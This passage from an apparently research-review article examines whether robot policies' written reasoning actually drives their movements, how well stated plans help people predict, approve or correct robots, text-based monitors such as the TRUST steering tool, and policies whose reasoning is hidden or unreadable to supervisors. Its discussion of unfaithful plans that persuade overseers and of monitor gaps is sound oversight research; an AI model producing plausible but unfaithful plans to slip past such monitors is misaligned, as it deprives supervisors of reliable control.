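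They then train one network to do two jobs. In one, it writes a text and a movement from the observation, as a robot policy would. In the other, it also receives the expert's movement and writes a text to explain it. The second job supplies candidate texts, and each candidate *z* gets a weight:

w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a) = p(a | z, o) · p(z | o) / q(z | o, a)

Here *a* is the expert's movement, *o* is the observation, *p* is the network's probability in the first job and *q* is its probability in the second. The weight is higher when the text makes the expert's movement more likely. It is lower when the network is likely to write the text only if it has already been given the movement, because a robot has to write its text before it moves. Ganai and colleagues pick one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and train a new policy on the chosen texts.

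This policy succeeded in 79.5% of attempts on the 90 simulated tasks of LIBERO-90, compared with 78.6% for a policy trained on all seven kinds of text and 75.9% for one trained on none. Its advantage over the policy trained on all seven is small, but its texts were half as long. The selection mostly kept subtasks, next moves and gripper positions, and included lists of visible objects only about 20% of the time. In driving, the collision rate was 0.30% with this method, compared with 0.38% when using every kind of text.

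The filter is imperfect. For a navigation task, Ganai and colleagues added subjective descriptions of the weather, which they expected to be useless. These descriptions still appeared in about 37% of the texts the filter selected, though less often than any other kind.

Their largest test on a physical arm shows how reasoning can be functional without being faithful. They ran each of four policies 117 times on a WidowX robot and made the policies act without writing anything. The policy trained on the selected texts succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 63% for the one trained on all the texts and 53% for the one trained without reasoning. Since the policies wrote no text, it can't have caused these movements, but learning to write it had improved the network's other abilities.

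When the robot does write, the selected texts may well influence its movements more, because a phrase such as "move left" is much more informative about the next movement than a list of everything on the table. But Ganai and colleagues didn't edit the texts, so their results don't show how much the words influence the movements.

Foutter and colleagues used a related idea as a training reward, favouring reasoning that made the final answer more predictable. Only 25.0% of the trained policy's outputs were fully consistent, a smaller share than before training, and its displacement error was 5.55. The two methods differ too much for this result to be evidence against Ganai and colleagues' selection, but it shows that rewarding predictive text doesn't guarantee text that fits the movement.

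### Hiding the goal from the controller

Another option is to block part of the direct path by limiting what the controller, the part of the policy that generates movements, receives. In Foutter and colleagues' ideal policy, the controller would receive only the final command. A real controller needs the camera to find the cup, but it doesn't necessarily need the original instruction. With *v* for the images and *q* for the instruction, the change is from

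π(a | z, v, q) to π(a | z, v)

π0.5 already works this way, since its controller reads the subtask but not the overall command. DeepThinkVLA doesn't, because the instruction and the reasoning both reach the step that generates its actions, as Trinh and colleagues point out. Changing this would mean blocking the action slots' access to the instruction and retraining the network.

Trinh and colleagues' experiment on LIBERO-Goal suggests how a policy would perform if its controller received the reasoning but not the instruction. When the instruction was wrong and the reasoning was correct, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 59.3% of attempts. Success should be close to the normal 97.3% if the wrong instruction can't reach the controller. When the instruction was correct and the reasoning was wrong, the policy succeeded in 76.5% of attempts. That rate should fall towards the 11.5% it scored when both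 were wrong, because the correct instruction could no longer make up for the error. Restricting the controller would therefore make a person's corrections to the reasoning more effective, but the policy's own reasoning mistakes would cause more failures.

This approach goes further than a reward for agreement, because information that only the instruction contains must pass through the text. It doesn't help when the policy can infer the goal from the images, as it usually can on LIBERO-Long and as π0.5 might from a sink full of plates. Someone could test whether π0.5 follows its subtask in front of such a sink by changing "pick up the plate" to "pick up the sponge" and seeing what the arm reaches for.

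A developer could also restrict the images, for example by giving the controller only those from the robot's wrist cameras, so that it has fewer clues about the overall task. But those cameras might not show a child's hand until it is too close.

Restricting the controller also doesn't guarantee that words keep their ordinary meaning. If reinforcement learning trained the text and the movements together and rewarded only success, the network could learn to swap the meanings of "left" and "right", as in the earlier example. Yin and colleagues' penalty for departing from the supervised version should make this less likely. A stronger safeguard would be to train the controller on subtasks written by people and then leave it unchanged while the rest of the policy learns.

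## Do stated plans help people understand what a robot will do?

People can predict a robot's next move much better from a short, true announcement than from its movement alone, but a robot policy's reasoning text is rarely that short and isn't always true. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, presents written reasoning as a way to help users understand robots. Whether people gain from reading it depends on what they can already tell from the movement, how fast they can read, and whether they notice when the text is wrong.

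### Predictable and legible motion

An observer can learn something about a robot's goal from its movements alone. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement.

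The most predictable path is not always the one that shows a robot's goal soonest. Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup that stands 20 cm to the right of a bowl, and the midpoint between them is 60 cm in front of its hand. The most predictable path is a straight line to the cup. But for the first part of that path the hand also gets closer to the bowl, so an observer can't easily tell which one it will pick up. A path that swings out to the right is less expected but shows the goal sooner.

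Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer as someone who expects robots to take efficient routes and judges each possible goal by how efficiently the movement so far would lead there. The legibility score, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates it, is

Legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

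Here *G* is the robot's true goal, P is the probability the observer assigns to that goal, and *f* is a weight that is larger early in the movement. The score is 1 if the observer is certain of the right goal from the beginning.

The numbers below come from a simplified version of this model, applied to the cup and the bowl. In this version, the observer considers only the shortest remaining route to each object, and every extra 5 cm makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. The curved path passes 15 cm to the right of the centre line at its halfway point, which makes it only 3 cm longer than the straight path. The score gives the four moments weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

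| Progress towards the objects | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter of the way | 55% | 66% |
| Halfway | 65% | 85% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 83% | 91% |
| Legibility score | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating a robot's movement beyond some point confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. They therefore limited how far a path could stray from the expected one.

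### What text can add

At the start of the movement, the observer can't tell from either path which object the robot will reach for. The sentence "Pick up the cup" can remove that uncertainty before the hand moves. If the observer believes it, the legibility score is close to 1 when the robot does reach for the cup. When the robot goes for the bowl instead, the score is close to 0, which is lower than it would be with no text.

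Text can also describe later steps, whereas the way a hand approaches a plate doesn't usually show whether the plate will end up in the sink or the cupboard. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), ten people imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot described its plan one step at a time, and after each step the participants chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. The study compared three step orders, and one designed to be informative worked well. A true plan may be of little use to a person in a hurry if the step that reveals the goal comes last.

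It is even harder to tell from a movement why a robot is making it. A car slows in much the same way for a pedestrian as for a turn, but a passenger will expect different things to happen next depending on the reason. According to *When2Talk* (2026), earlier research found that explaining why a vehicle acts can improve understanding and trust more than only describing the action.

A stated plan helps people only if it correctly describes what the robot is about to do, appears early enough to be read, and stays accurate long enough to be used.

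### Half a second of movement, fifty words of text

DeepThinkVLA writes about fifty words before every ten movements. LIBERO normally runs at 20 steps per second, so ten movements last half a second. Adults read roughly four words per second, and they need about a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal. The time a reader has left to decide what to do is

time left = time the text stays valid − reading time − reaction time

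For DeepThinkVLA this is 0.5 − 12.5 − 0.25, or about −12 seconds. By the time someone finished reading one text, the robot could have written 25 more. A full attempt of 300 steps lasts 15 seconds and can contain 30 texts, which would take over six minutes to read.

The calculation leaves out the time the robot spends writing, when a person could already be reading. Embodied Chain-of-Thought needed 5.0 seconds per step on LIBERO in Duan and colleagues' tests, enough to read about twenty words. But developers are working to remove that delay, and each speedup leaves less time to read.

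A subtask is much easier to use. "Pick up the plate" takes about a second to read. If the subtask lasts eight seconds, the reader has 8 − 1 − 0.25 = 6.75 seconds left to decide whether the robot should pick up the plate and to stop it if not. Most of a high-level plan stays the same from one step to the next, so a display could show the current subtask and update only when it changes.

Even then, the reader may not learn when the movement will happen. Karnik and colleagues detected no finger movement within ten steps of about three-quarters of the intentions to grasp or release that they counted. Someone with a hand near the gripper would know it was going to close, but not whether it would close now or in five seconds.

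Passengers in a car have less time to read and respond to a stated plan. The sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" takes about 3.5 seconds to read, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 35 metres in that time. A passenger who reads it learns why the car is braking, but could rarely use it to prevent a mistake.

### Announcements and prediction

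*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much short texts help people predict what a robot will do next. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten videos of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, and chose its next action from six options. In the videos, Spot was about to turn, pass someone, set off or deal with a pedestrian at a crossing.

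| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text on the robot | about 88% |

The test favoured text because the words "TURNING LEFT" nearly repeated one of the answers and the videos enlarged the display so that everyone could read it. A pedestrian on a real pavement might see the robot from behind and be unable to read the display. Still, the 44-point gap between text and body movement is too large for these advantages alone to explain.

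People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they predicted what the robot would do. Without any signal, they did no better than guessing, yet rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. When the robot signaled with body movement, their accuracy tripled but their confidence fell to about 4.2. Differences in trust weren't statistically significant. A visible contradiction between text and movement is the best evidence a bystander could have that the text is unreliable, but trust fell only slightly when signals contradicted each other, for instance when the text described a right turn and the body leaned left.

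Predicting a robot from a video is easier than working with one. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement *u* was a blend of the person's command and the robot's own:

u = (1 − α) · u(human) + α · u(robot)

The weight α rose as the robot became more confident in its guess. A wrong guess pulled the arm towards the wrong object, and the person had to steer against it without knowing why. In some trials, a screen showed or a voice announced the robot's current guess. This significantly improved the match between the robot's guess and the person's goal, and people made fewer corrections. The guessing and steering software was the same in every assisted trial, so the improvement came from telling people the guess.

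More detail didn't reliably help, which is a bad sign for a fifty-word reasoning trace. Displays that showed every candidate object and the robot's confidence in each didn't consistently improve alignment or trust over displays that showed only the top guess. When people placed groceries on shelves, 52% preferred the detailed display and 24% the simple one, but when they sorted recycling from a cluttered table, 16% preferred the detailed display and 48% the simple one.

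These results also depend on the message being faithful by design. The software used the guess shown on the screen to compute the robot's share of the movement, so a person who saw the wrong object highlighted could be sure that the arm would pull towards it. Most VLAs lack this link, so people cannot assume that a sentence a VLA writes before it moves matches what it will do.

Early information can also help people catch errors. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to give a robot instructions, watch it work, and say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers set the robot up to misunderstand some of the instructions. Its screen eyes always looked at its target, and in one of the two conditions they also showed a small reflection of the target. When the robot went for the wrong object, people stopped it after 4.66 seconds on average with the reflections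 and 5.52 seconds without them. The cue was a picture, which takes less time to understand than a sentence, and the participants had nothing to do but watch.

A supervisor with other work may not look at a robot's stated plan at all. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while they sorted objects into categories, and said they had difficulty dividing their attention. The robot explored significantly more ground when it had learned when to call for help than when it called at a fixed threshold or never called. Busy people may likewise need a signal to know when to read a plan on a screen.

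### Good driving with a bad explanation

In all these studies the useful message was true. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what false ones do. They made simulated driving videos in which a car drove correctly and announced what it was doing and why. Each of 232 people watched nine driving situations three times, with identical driving but different explanations. For a car that brakes for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, and a third also said that the car was merging right. People gave these average ratings out of 10:

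| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Preference for relying on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell by nearly half, although the driving was the same. A wrong reason lowered confidence even when the car did exactly what it announced, and announcing a wrong action as well caused a smaller further drop. Confidence also fell further if the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident.

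Some of this distrust may be sensible, since a car that describes a pedestrian as a cyclist could be getting other things wrong too. But if the text has little effect on the path, as with ORION, a bad description is only weak evidence of bad driving. The study's design also made the errors easy to spot, because each person saw the accurate version too and could compare the words with the road. The study didn't include the more dangerous case, where the explanation sounds right and the driving is wrong.

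An earlier paper, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), also reports that talking can reduce people's trust in a robot. People trusted the robot less after it disagreed with them about a shared task and said, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The researchers suspected that "I think" sounded too hesitant, so they removed it and tested 52 more people, but trust was about the same. Several participants thought the robot was wrong, and nothing in its statement let them check whether it knew the best way.

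### Can people tell when to believe the text?

Ideally, an explanation would raise trust when a robot is right and lower it when the robot is wrong. The closest test of this, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used exam questions instead of robots. The participants were school leavers who could follow the physics, chemistry and mathematics involved but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged whether eight answers from a language model were correct, when half were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy rates that the study reports.

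| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The figures from Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, by making them accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 2 or even 5 points could easily be chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they use to measure false trust, was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% in the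 group with traces.

The traces clearly failed to help people reject wrong answers. People still accepted more than half of these answers, and only the arguments against an answer seemed to lower that rate much. A robot's reasoning trace resembles the one-sided explanations in this study, since it gives reasons for the next movement and seldom any against it. The comparison has limits, because someone watching a robot can often see that it has picked up the wrong object, though by then it may be too late.

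People are also bad at recognising unfaithful explanations when they see them in isolation. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), a language model sometimes gave deliberately misleading reasons for its suggestions, and these reduced people's trust. But according to Palod and colleagues' summary of that work, people who saw such answers in isolation found them just as trustworthy as honest ones. A robot's supervisor likewise sees only one text for each movement, with no honest version to compare it with.

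People may trust a robot more when its explanations satisfy them, but a satisfying explanation can be false. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted the robot more. The correlation was similarly strong for all three kinds of explanation tested, but it doesn't show that satisfaction caused the trust. People who already liked the robot may have judged its explanations more generously.

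Explanations don't always raise trust, however. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, adding explanations to a language model's plans made no significant difference, and the correctness of the plans seemed to matter more. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examined programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Shorter explanations, which covered only why the program chose one action over a particular alternative, led to higher trust. Because the program was trustworthy, the full explanations made people's trust less accurate.

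Explanations are most useful when they reveal a weakness that people couldn't otherwise see. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a robot that searched buildings for threats and reported whether the buildings were safe. One version had a faulty camera and missed anything it could detect only by sight. People working with that version tended to make better decisions when it gave better explanations, such as which sensors its assessment relied on or how confident it was. A VLA could help in a similar way by reporting that it can't see the handle, provided that this is true.

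### Prediction without control

Someone who only wants to know what a robot will do next needs its stated plans to match its movements. Policies A and B from the earlier example do equally well at this, so a person who worked beside them for months would become equally confident in both.

With policy A, that confidence would prove misplaced if the person tried to correct a plan, because the arm would usually reach for the nearer object anyway.

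User studies rarely test for this. *CoRI* (2025) studies robots that announce their intentions before touching someone. Its questionnaire asks whether the robot's actions matched what it communicated, which measures agreement. A better test would let people work with both policies, ask them to predict how much a correction will change the robot's movement, and then let them make one.

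## Can a stated plan be used to prevent a harmful movement?

A stated plan can help a supervisor prevent a harmful movement, but how faithful it has to be depends on how she uses it. The plan only has to predict the movement if she will stop the robot when the plan looks dangerous, but it has to cause the movement if she will correct the plan and let the robot continue. When Karnik and colleagues corrected the reasoning of two policies while the policies were generating it, a car had fewer collisions on difficult drives, but a robot arm succeeded no more often than before.

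### Approving, monitoring, correcting and investigating

Suppose the cup in the earlier example is full of boiling water. The cup is nearer than the bowl, so policies A and B both write "Pick up the cup". The robot waits for approval before it moves, and the supervisor refuses. Her refusal works equally well with either policy, because the program blocks the movement no matter what would have caused it.

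Requiring approval of a plan before the robot moves can prevent a harmful movement if the robot's movements match its plans in the scenes where something could go wrong. The plan does not have to cause the movement, but a match in those scenes is more likely when it does than when the plan and the movement are separate responses to the same image.

If the supervisor asks for a different plan, the robot's movement must change with it, which agreement between the original plan and movement doesn't guarantee. If she has the plan changed to "Pick up the bowl" and approves it, policy A still reaches for the boiling water 80% of the time, compared with 20% for policy B. Approval also takes time, so it suits a subtask that lasts several seconds better than it suits DeepThinkVLA, which produces thirty texts in fifteen seconds.

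Automatic monitoring, in which a program checks each stated plan and raises an alarm if it finds an error, has the lowest requirement. Errors in the plan only have to accompany errors in the movement more often than they would by chance, even if the plan neither causes nor explains the movement. The monitor will still miss every harmful movement whose stated plan is correct.

Correction has the highest requirement, because it depends on actionability. Any text that can correct a robot can also mislead it.

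An investigator who finds "the road is clear" in a car's records after a crash wants to know whether that false belief caused the crash. The text can help answer this only if it influenced that particular decision or accurately described what did. An average over many scenes doesn't settle this, since the influence of Alpamayo-1.5's text seems to vary greatly between scenes. But an investigator has time to test the decision itself. If the car stored its images, text and random seed, she can rerun the decision with a corrected sentence and see whether the path changes. A record that allows this is much more useful than the text alone.

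### Steering a sentence before it is finished

Karnik and colleagues built TRUST, a tool that estimates whether a policy's unfinished reasoning will turn out to be correct and changes the next words if it probably won't.

To train it, they had the policy write six texts for each scene and kept the scenes in which the texts contradicted each other. A vision-language model judged a text correct only if the images supported its claims and its proposed behaviour suited the scene. The researchers discarded texts that the model couldn't classify.

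They then trained a second network, the value model, on 49,303 of these driving texts. It receives the images and the text so far, and estimates

V = P(the finished text will be correct | images, text so far)

While V stays above a threshold, the policy writes as usual. When V falls below it, TRUST takes the policy's ten most likely next tokens and adjusts their probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β · g)

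Here *g* is the value model's log-odds that the text will end up correct if that token comes next, and β sets the strength of the steering. β was 15 for driving. Suppose the policy gives "proceed" a probability of 80% and "stop" 5%, and *g* is 0.2 higher for "stop". The adjustment multiplies the odds of "stop" over "proceed" by e^(15 × 0.2) ≈ 20, which makes "stop" slightly more likely. The policy then continues from the chosen token and generates its movement from the finished text. The policy's weights never change, and the value model does not need access to them.

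In 730 texts that Alpamayo-1.5 wrote for new scenes, the value model flagged 86.4% of the incorrect texts and 10.3% of the correct ones. Of about 209 flags, 57 were false alarms. Steering raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the incorrect texts but made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. In one scene, the policy's plan without steering was to nudge left around a stopped vehicle that did not exist. With steering, the plan was to stop at the stop sign ahead.

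For comparison, Karnik and colleagues had the policy write four complete texts and used the one the value model rated highest. This method took about as long as steering but reached only 85.9%, partly because it can't help when all four texts are wrong.

### Fewer collisions on the hard clips

To test whether better text made the car drive better, Karnik and colleagues ran the policy on 888 clips in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator. They also reported separate results for 300 "challenging" clips, in which the car had strayed more than 30 metres from the human driver's path when it used its own text. The counts below were calculated from their percentages. A close encounter means the car came within half a metre of another road user without hitting them.

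| | Own text | Best of four texts | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 46 (15.33%) | 46 (15.33%) | 32 (10.67%) |
| Close encounters, 300 hard clips | 15 (5.00%) | 11 (3.67%) | 18 (6.00%) |
| Collisions, all 888 clips | 144 (16.22%) | 145 (16.33%) | 136 (15.32%) |

The fall in collisions is statistically significant on the hard clips but not across all 888. By subtraction, collisions on the other 588 clips rose from 98 to 104, though that could easily be chance, so the whole benefit came from the hard clips. Close encounters on the hard clips rose slightly, so a few of the avoided crashes may have become near misses. Collisions and close encounters together still fell significantly on those clips, from 61 to 50.

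The hard clips were chosen by how badly the first run went. Some of those runs were probably just unlucky, so a second attempt would tend to look better even if nothing had improved. But the best-of-four method drove the same clips and had exactly as many collisions as the unsteered policy, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop in collisions. It may explain more of the improvement in the path, since the car's maximum distance from the human driver's path averaged 67.33 metres with its own text, 61.67 with the best of four and 59.56 with TRUST.

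### Did the car brake because of its text?

Karnik and colleagues measured how much the car slowed after its text contained words such as "stop", "yield" or "slow down". They compared its speed just before the text with its lowest speed over the next second. On the hard clips, steering increased the number of these braking statements 2.2 times, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing after them 2.9 times, from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The car therefore slowed about 27% more per statement.

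The totals alone are weak evidence, because a policy that writes about braking more often will also do so more often when the car is slowing anyway. Comparing whole drives is more informative, since the steering acts only on the text. On average, the car drove 2.57 metres per second faster than the human driver with its own text, and 2.27 faster with steering. In a separate example, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, and its text called for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted a text about stopping for the arrow, the predicted path slowed towards a stop, and its average displacement error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. Together with Nguyen and colleagues' invented obstacles, these results are good evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 acts on sentences about braking.

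It's less clear that the collisions fell because the sentences were correct. A policy that writes "stop" more than twice as often may drive more cautiously, which would reduce collisions even if some sentences didn't fit the scene. Inserting the same number of braking sentences at random moments would show how much of the benefit comes from caution alone.

### A corrected text and an unchanged arm

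TRUST improved DeepThinkVLA's text even more. The share of correct claims about what the gripper held rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Task success, however, stayed at about 78%. The steering changed the outcome of 145 of the 1,509 attempts, turning 68 from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

With the corrected text, the fingers moved in the stated direction after 14.0% of these intentions to grasp or release, up from 9.0%, and in the opposite direction after 10.4%, down from 14.9%. The share followed by any detectable finger movement hardly changed, from 23.9% to 24.4%. The simplest explanation is that the corrected text described the fingers' movements better without causing more of them. This is a small improvement for someone who approves plans before the robot moves, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change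 what the arm does.

### The judge and the delay

TRUST may partly have learned the preferences of Claude Opus 5, the AI judge that decided which texts were correct. Karnik and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the driving texts from 100 randomly chosen scenes. By Sol's standards, steering still raised correctness, from 67.8% to 79.5%, but the improvement was smaller than by Claude's. The value model caught 71.2% of the errors by Sol's standards, compared with 86.4% by Claude's.

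The judge also received only images from four cameras at a single instant, which can't show movement. It was told to accept a claim that a vehicle was merging or cutting in only if the vehicle's position made this obvious. The researchers excluded the texts it marked as unclear, so the scores are least informative about sudden movements by other road users, to which a car has to react fastest.

Steering with TRUST adds about 81% to Alpamayo-1.5's computing time. Each step takes about 2.3 seconds, which implies about 1.25 without TRUST, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels about 10 metres in the extra second. With DeepThinkVLA, TRUST takes about 4.4 seconds to prepare half a second of movement. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent. It describes a faster monitor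 that doesn't read a plan. This monitor compares the motion of the robot and nearby objects with successful demonstrations, and can raise an alarm in under a tenth of a second.

### What even a faithful plan leaves out

Many injuries depend on details that even a faithful plan leaves to the controller. "Pick up the cup", for example, doesn't specify the grip or the speed. An arm whose moving part has an effective mass of 5 kg carries about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy at 0.25 metres per second and 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second, so the same plan could result in a person being hit with 16 times the energy.

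A stated plan could include some details of how the robot will move. For example, a policy could write "approach slowly and stop on contact", and a researcher could test whether editing "slowly" changes the speed. But the exact force at contact depends on what the robot's fingers touch, which isn't known when the policy writes the plan.

A faithful plan can also be false, as with the car that overlooked the fallen tree. If a robot writes "The pan is empty, so move it to the sink" when the pan is full of hot oil, a supervisor who reads only the text will approve the plan. She can catch the error only by looking at the pan. For the same reason, TRUST's value model receives the camera images as well as the text, but its view is no better than the policy's.

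Even a safe plan based on true beliefs can end badly, because robot arms often miss or drop things, as described earlier, and equipment can fail. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults such as delayed images and actions that drift from their intended values. If a frozen camera feed shows an empty table, for example, the policy may write a good plan for the table as it was a few seconds ago. The paper's monitor checks whether the images change as they should, given how the robot's joints have moved, and doesn't check any text. It tries to recover from some faults, and brings the robot to a controlled failure when the images are too stale to trust. It raised task success by 7.0 percentage points under drifting actions and 9.8 under delayed images.

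### An imperfect warning beside physical safeguards

A stated plan can still help prevent harm, because physical safeguards have gaps too. A force limit can keep an arm from crushing a hand, but it won't stop the arm from gently putting a foil tray in a microwave. The harm there comes from what the robot decides to do, and a plan such as "Put the foil tray in the microwave" may be the earliest sign of that decision. Suppose physical safeguards prevent 900 of every 1,000 movements that would otherwise cause harm, and a text monitor catches 30 of the remaining 100. The monitor misses most of those 100, but it still reduces the number that cause harm by 30%.

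The drawback is false alarms. In Karnik and colleagues' test, about a quarter of the texts were wrong. If only one in a hundred were wrong and the value model's error rates stayed the same, 10,000 texts would produce about 86 correct alarms and 1,020 false ones. A car that braked hard at every alarm would itself be dangerous. TRUST responds to an alarm by steering a sentence, so a false alarm does less harm, though it can still turn a correct text into an incorrect one.

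People may also pay less attention to the robot once they have a plan to read. The user studies described earlier suggest that explanations do little to help people reject wrong answers.

A sensible rule would be to let a stated plan slow or stop a robot but never relax another safeguard, such as a force or speed limit, however safe the plan sounds. An unfaithful plan could then cause unnecessary stops, but it couldn't switch off those safeguards. The rule suits a slow arm over a table better than a car in fast traffic, where stopping can be dangerous.

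### Policies with no plan to read

Several policies from 2026 give supervisors little or nothing to read before a movement. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA and several universities trained policies to write reasoning but blocked the action generator from reading the text for the current step. In the notation used earlier, the movement follows π(a | o) instead of π(a | z, o). They compared this with policies of the same design that read their text before acting, and others that never learned to write any:

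| Test | No reasoning | Text read before acting | Text hidden from the action generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| RMBench, long tasks that need memory, success | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Closed-loop driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

Hiding the text barely reduced performance, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to write it. On LIBERO and in driving, the policy can skip the text altogether, which cuts the time to produce a movement from 495 to 147 milliseconds for the arm and from 269 to 127 for the car.

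Lu and colleagues point out that the policy could still write its reasoning while it moves, which might help people interpret its behaviour, but they leave this to future work. The text would come too late for anyone to approve the movement beforehand, and it couldn't correct the movement under way. It might explain the movement accurately without causing it, like the explanations of a policy that decides before it explains.

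The memory tasks are an exception because the policy adds each subtask it writes to a list and reads the list at later steps. In one task, the robot must press a button a certain number of times, and only the list records the count. The policy succeeded in 74.3% of attempts, compared with 7.7% for the version without reasoning or a list. A person who corrected an entry could probably change what the robot did next, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

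If nobody else edits a policy's written plan, reading it before acting adds computation but no information, because the policy wrote it from the same images and instruction that the action generator already has. A supervisor who writes "the pan is full of hot oil" into the plan may add something the cameras can't show. If the action generator doesn't read the plan, the supervisor loses this way of correcting the robot, and a benchmark in which the robot works alone can't measure this loss.

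Other designs replace the words with numbers. *LaRA-VLA*, the policy in *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026), performs its intermediate steps in the network's hidden states and generates no reasoning text when it runs. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that language is too coarse for controlling movement, because a sentence such as "first open the drawer, then put the bowl inside" covers many action chunks and gives little information about the geometry of the next one. The policy in that paper generates a series of numerical vectors, called continuous thoughts, which the action generator uses directly. It averaged 64.0% success on LIBERO-PRO, another harder version of LIBERO, compared with 58.0% for π0.5.

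During training, a second copy of the network must also predict the right movement from the same vectors. Wu, Matsushima and Ota call this verification, but it tests whether the vectors are useful to another network. They also left out connections that would have let the action generator bypass the vectors. The vectors may therefore influence the arm more than DeepThinkVLA's fifty words do, but people can't read them, so they couldn't help a supervisor decide whether to press the stop button. Someone could train another network to translate them into words, but the translation would need the same tests of faithfulness as any other stated plan.

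Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find written reasoning slow and partly irrelevant to the movement, so *VisualThink-VLA* replaces it with a compact selection of visual evidence. That evidence might show a supervisor what the policy was using, but not what the robot was going to do.

Supervisors of such policies have to monitor something else. *OGAM* (2026) tracks which objects a policy's attention falls on and compares the pattern with that of a successful run with the same objects and kind of action. A mismatch indicates that something is unusual, but it doesn't show what the arm will do next. Unusual requests may also have no successful run to compare against. In the study, none of the four policies completed any of 24 new instructions that were feasible in the scene.

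### What the rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Cegate's *The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers must, where relevant, adapt a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some level of autonomy so that it communicates its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". It isn't obvious whether this covers a robot policy whose weights stay fixed after training.

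The requirement is one of the Regulation's ergonomic principles, and it doesn't explicitly require the announced reason to have caused the movement. A policy that wrote plausible captions for its movements might appear to comply, although a false reason would hardly serve the requirement's purpose. A policy that reasons in hidden numbers instead of words would need another way to announce its actions. The principles also include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which counts against having a person approve every sentence a robot writes.

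The Regulation's rules on control systems are stricter, but they don't depend on a readable plan. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. A manufacturer could meet the correction rule without a written plan. If it relied on edits to the plan, it would need evidence of actionability, and a robot like DeepThinkVLA would probably fail. Software that performs a safety function must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year for the authorities. The data need not include the reasoning text of an ordinary robot policy.

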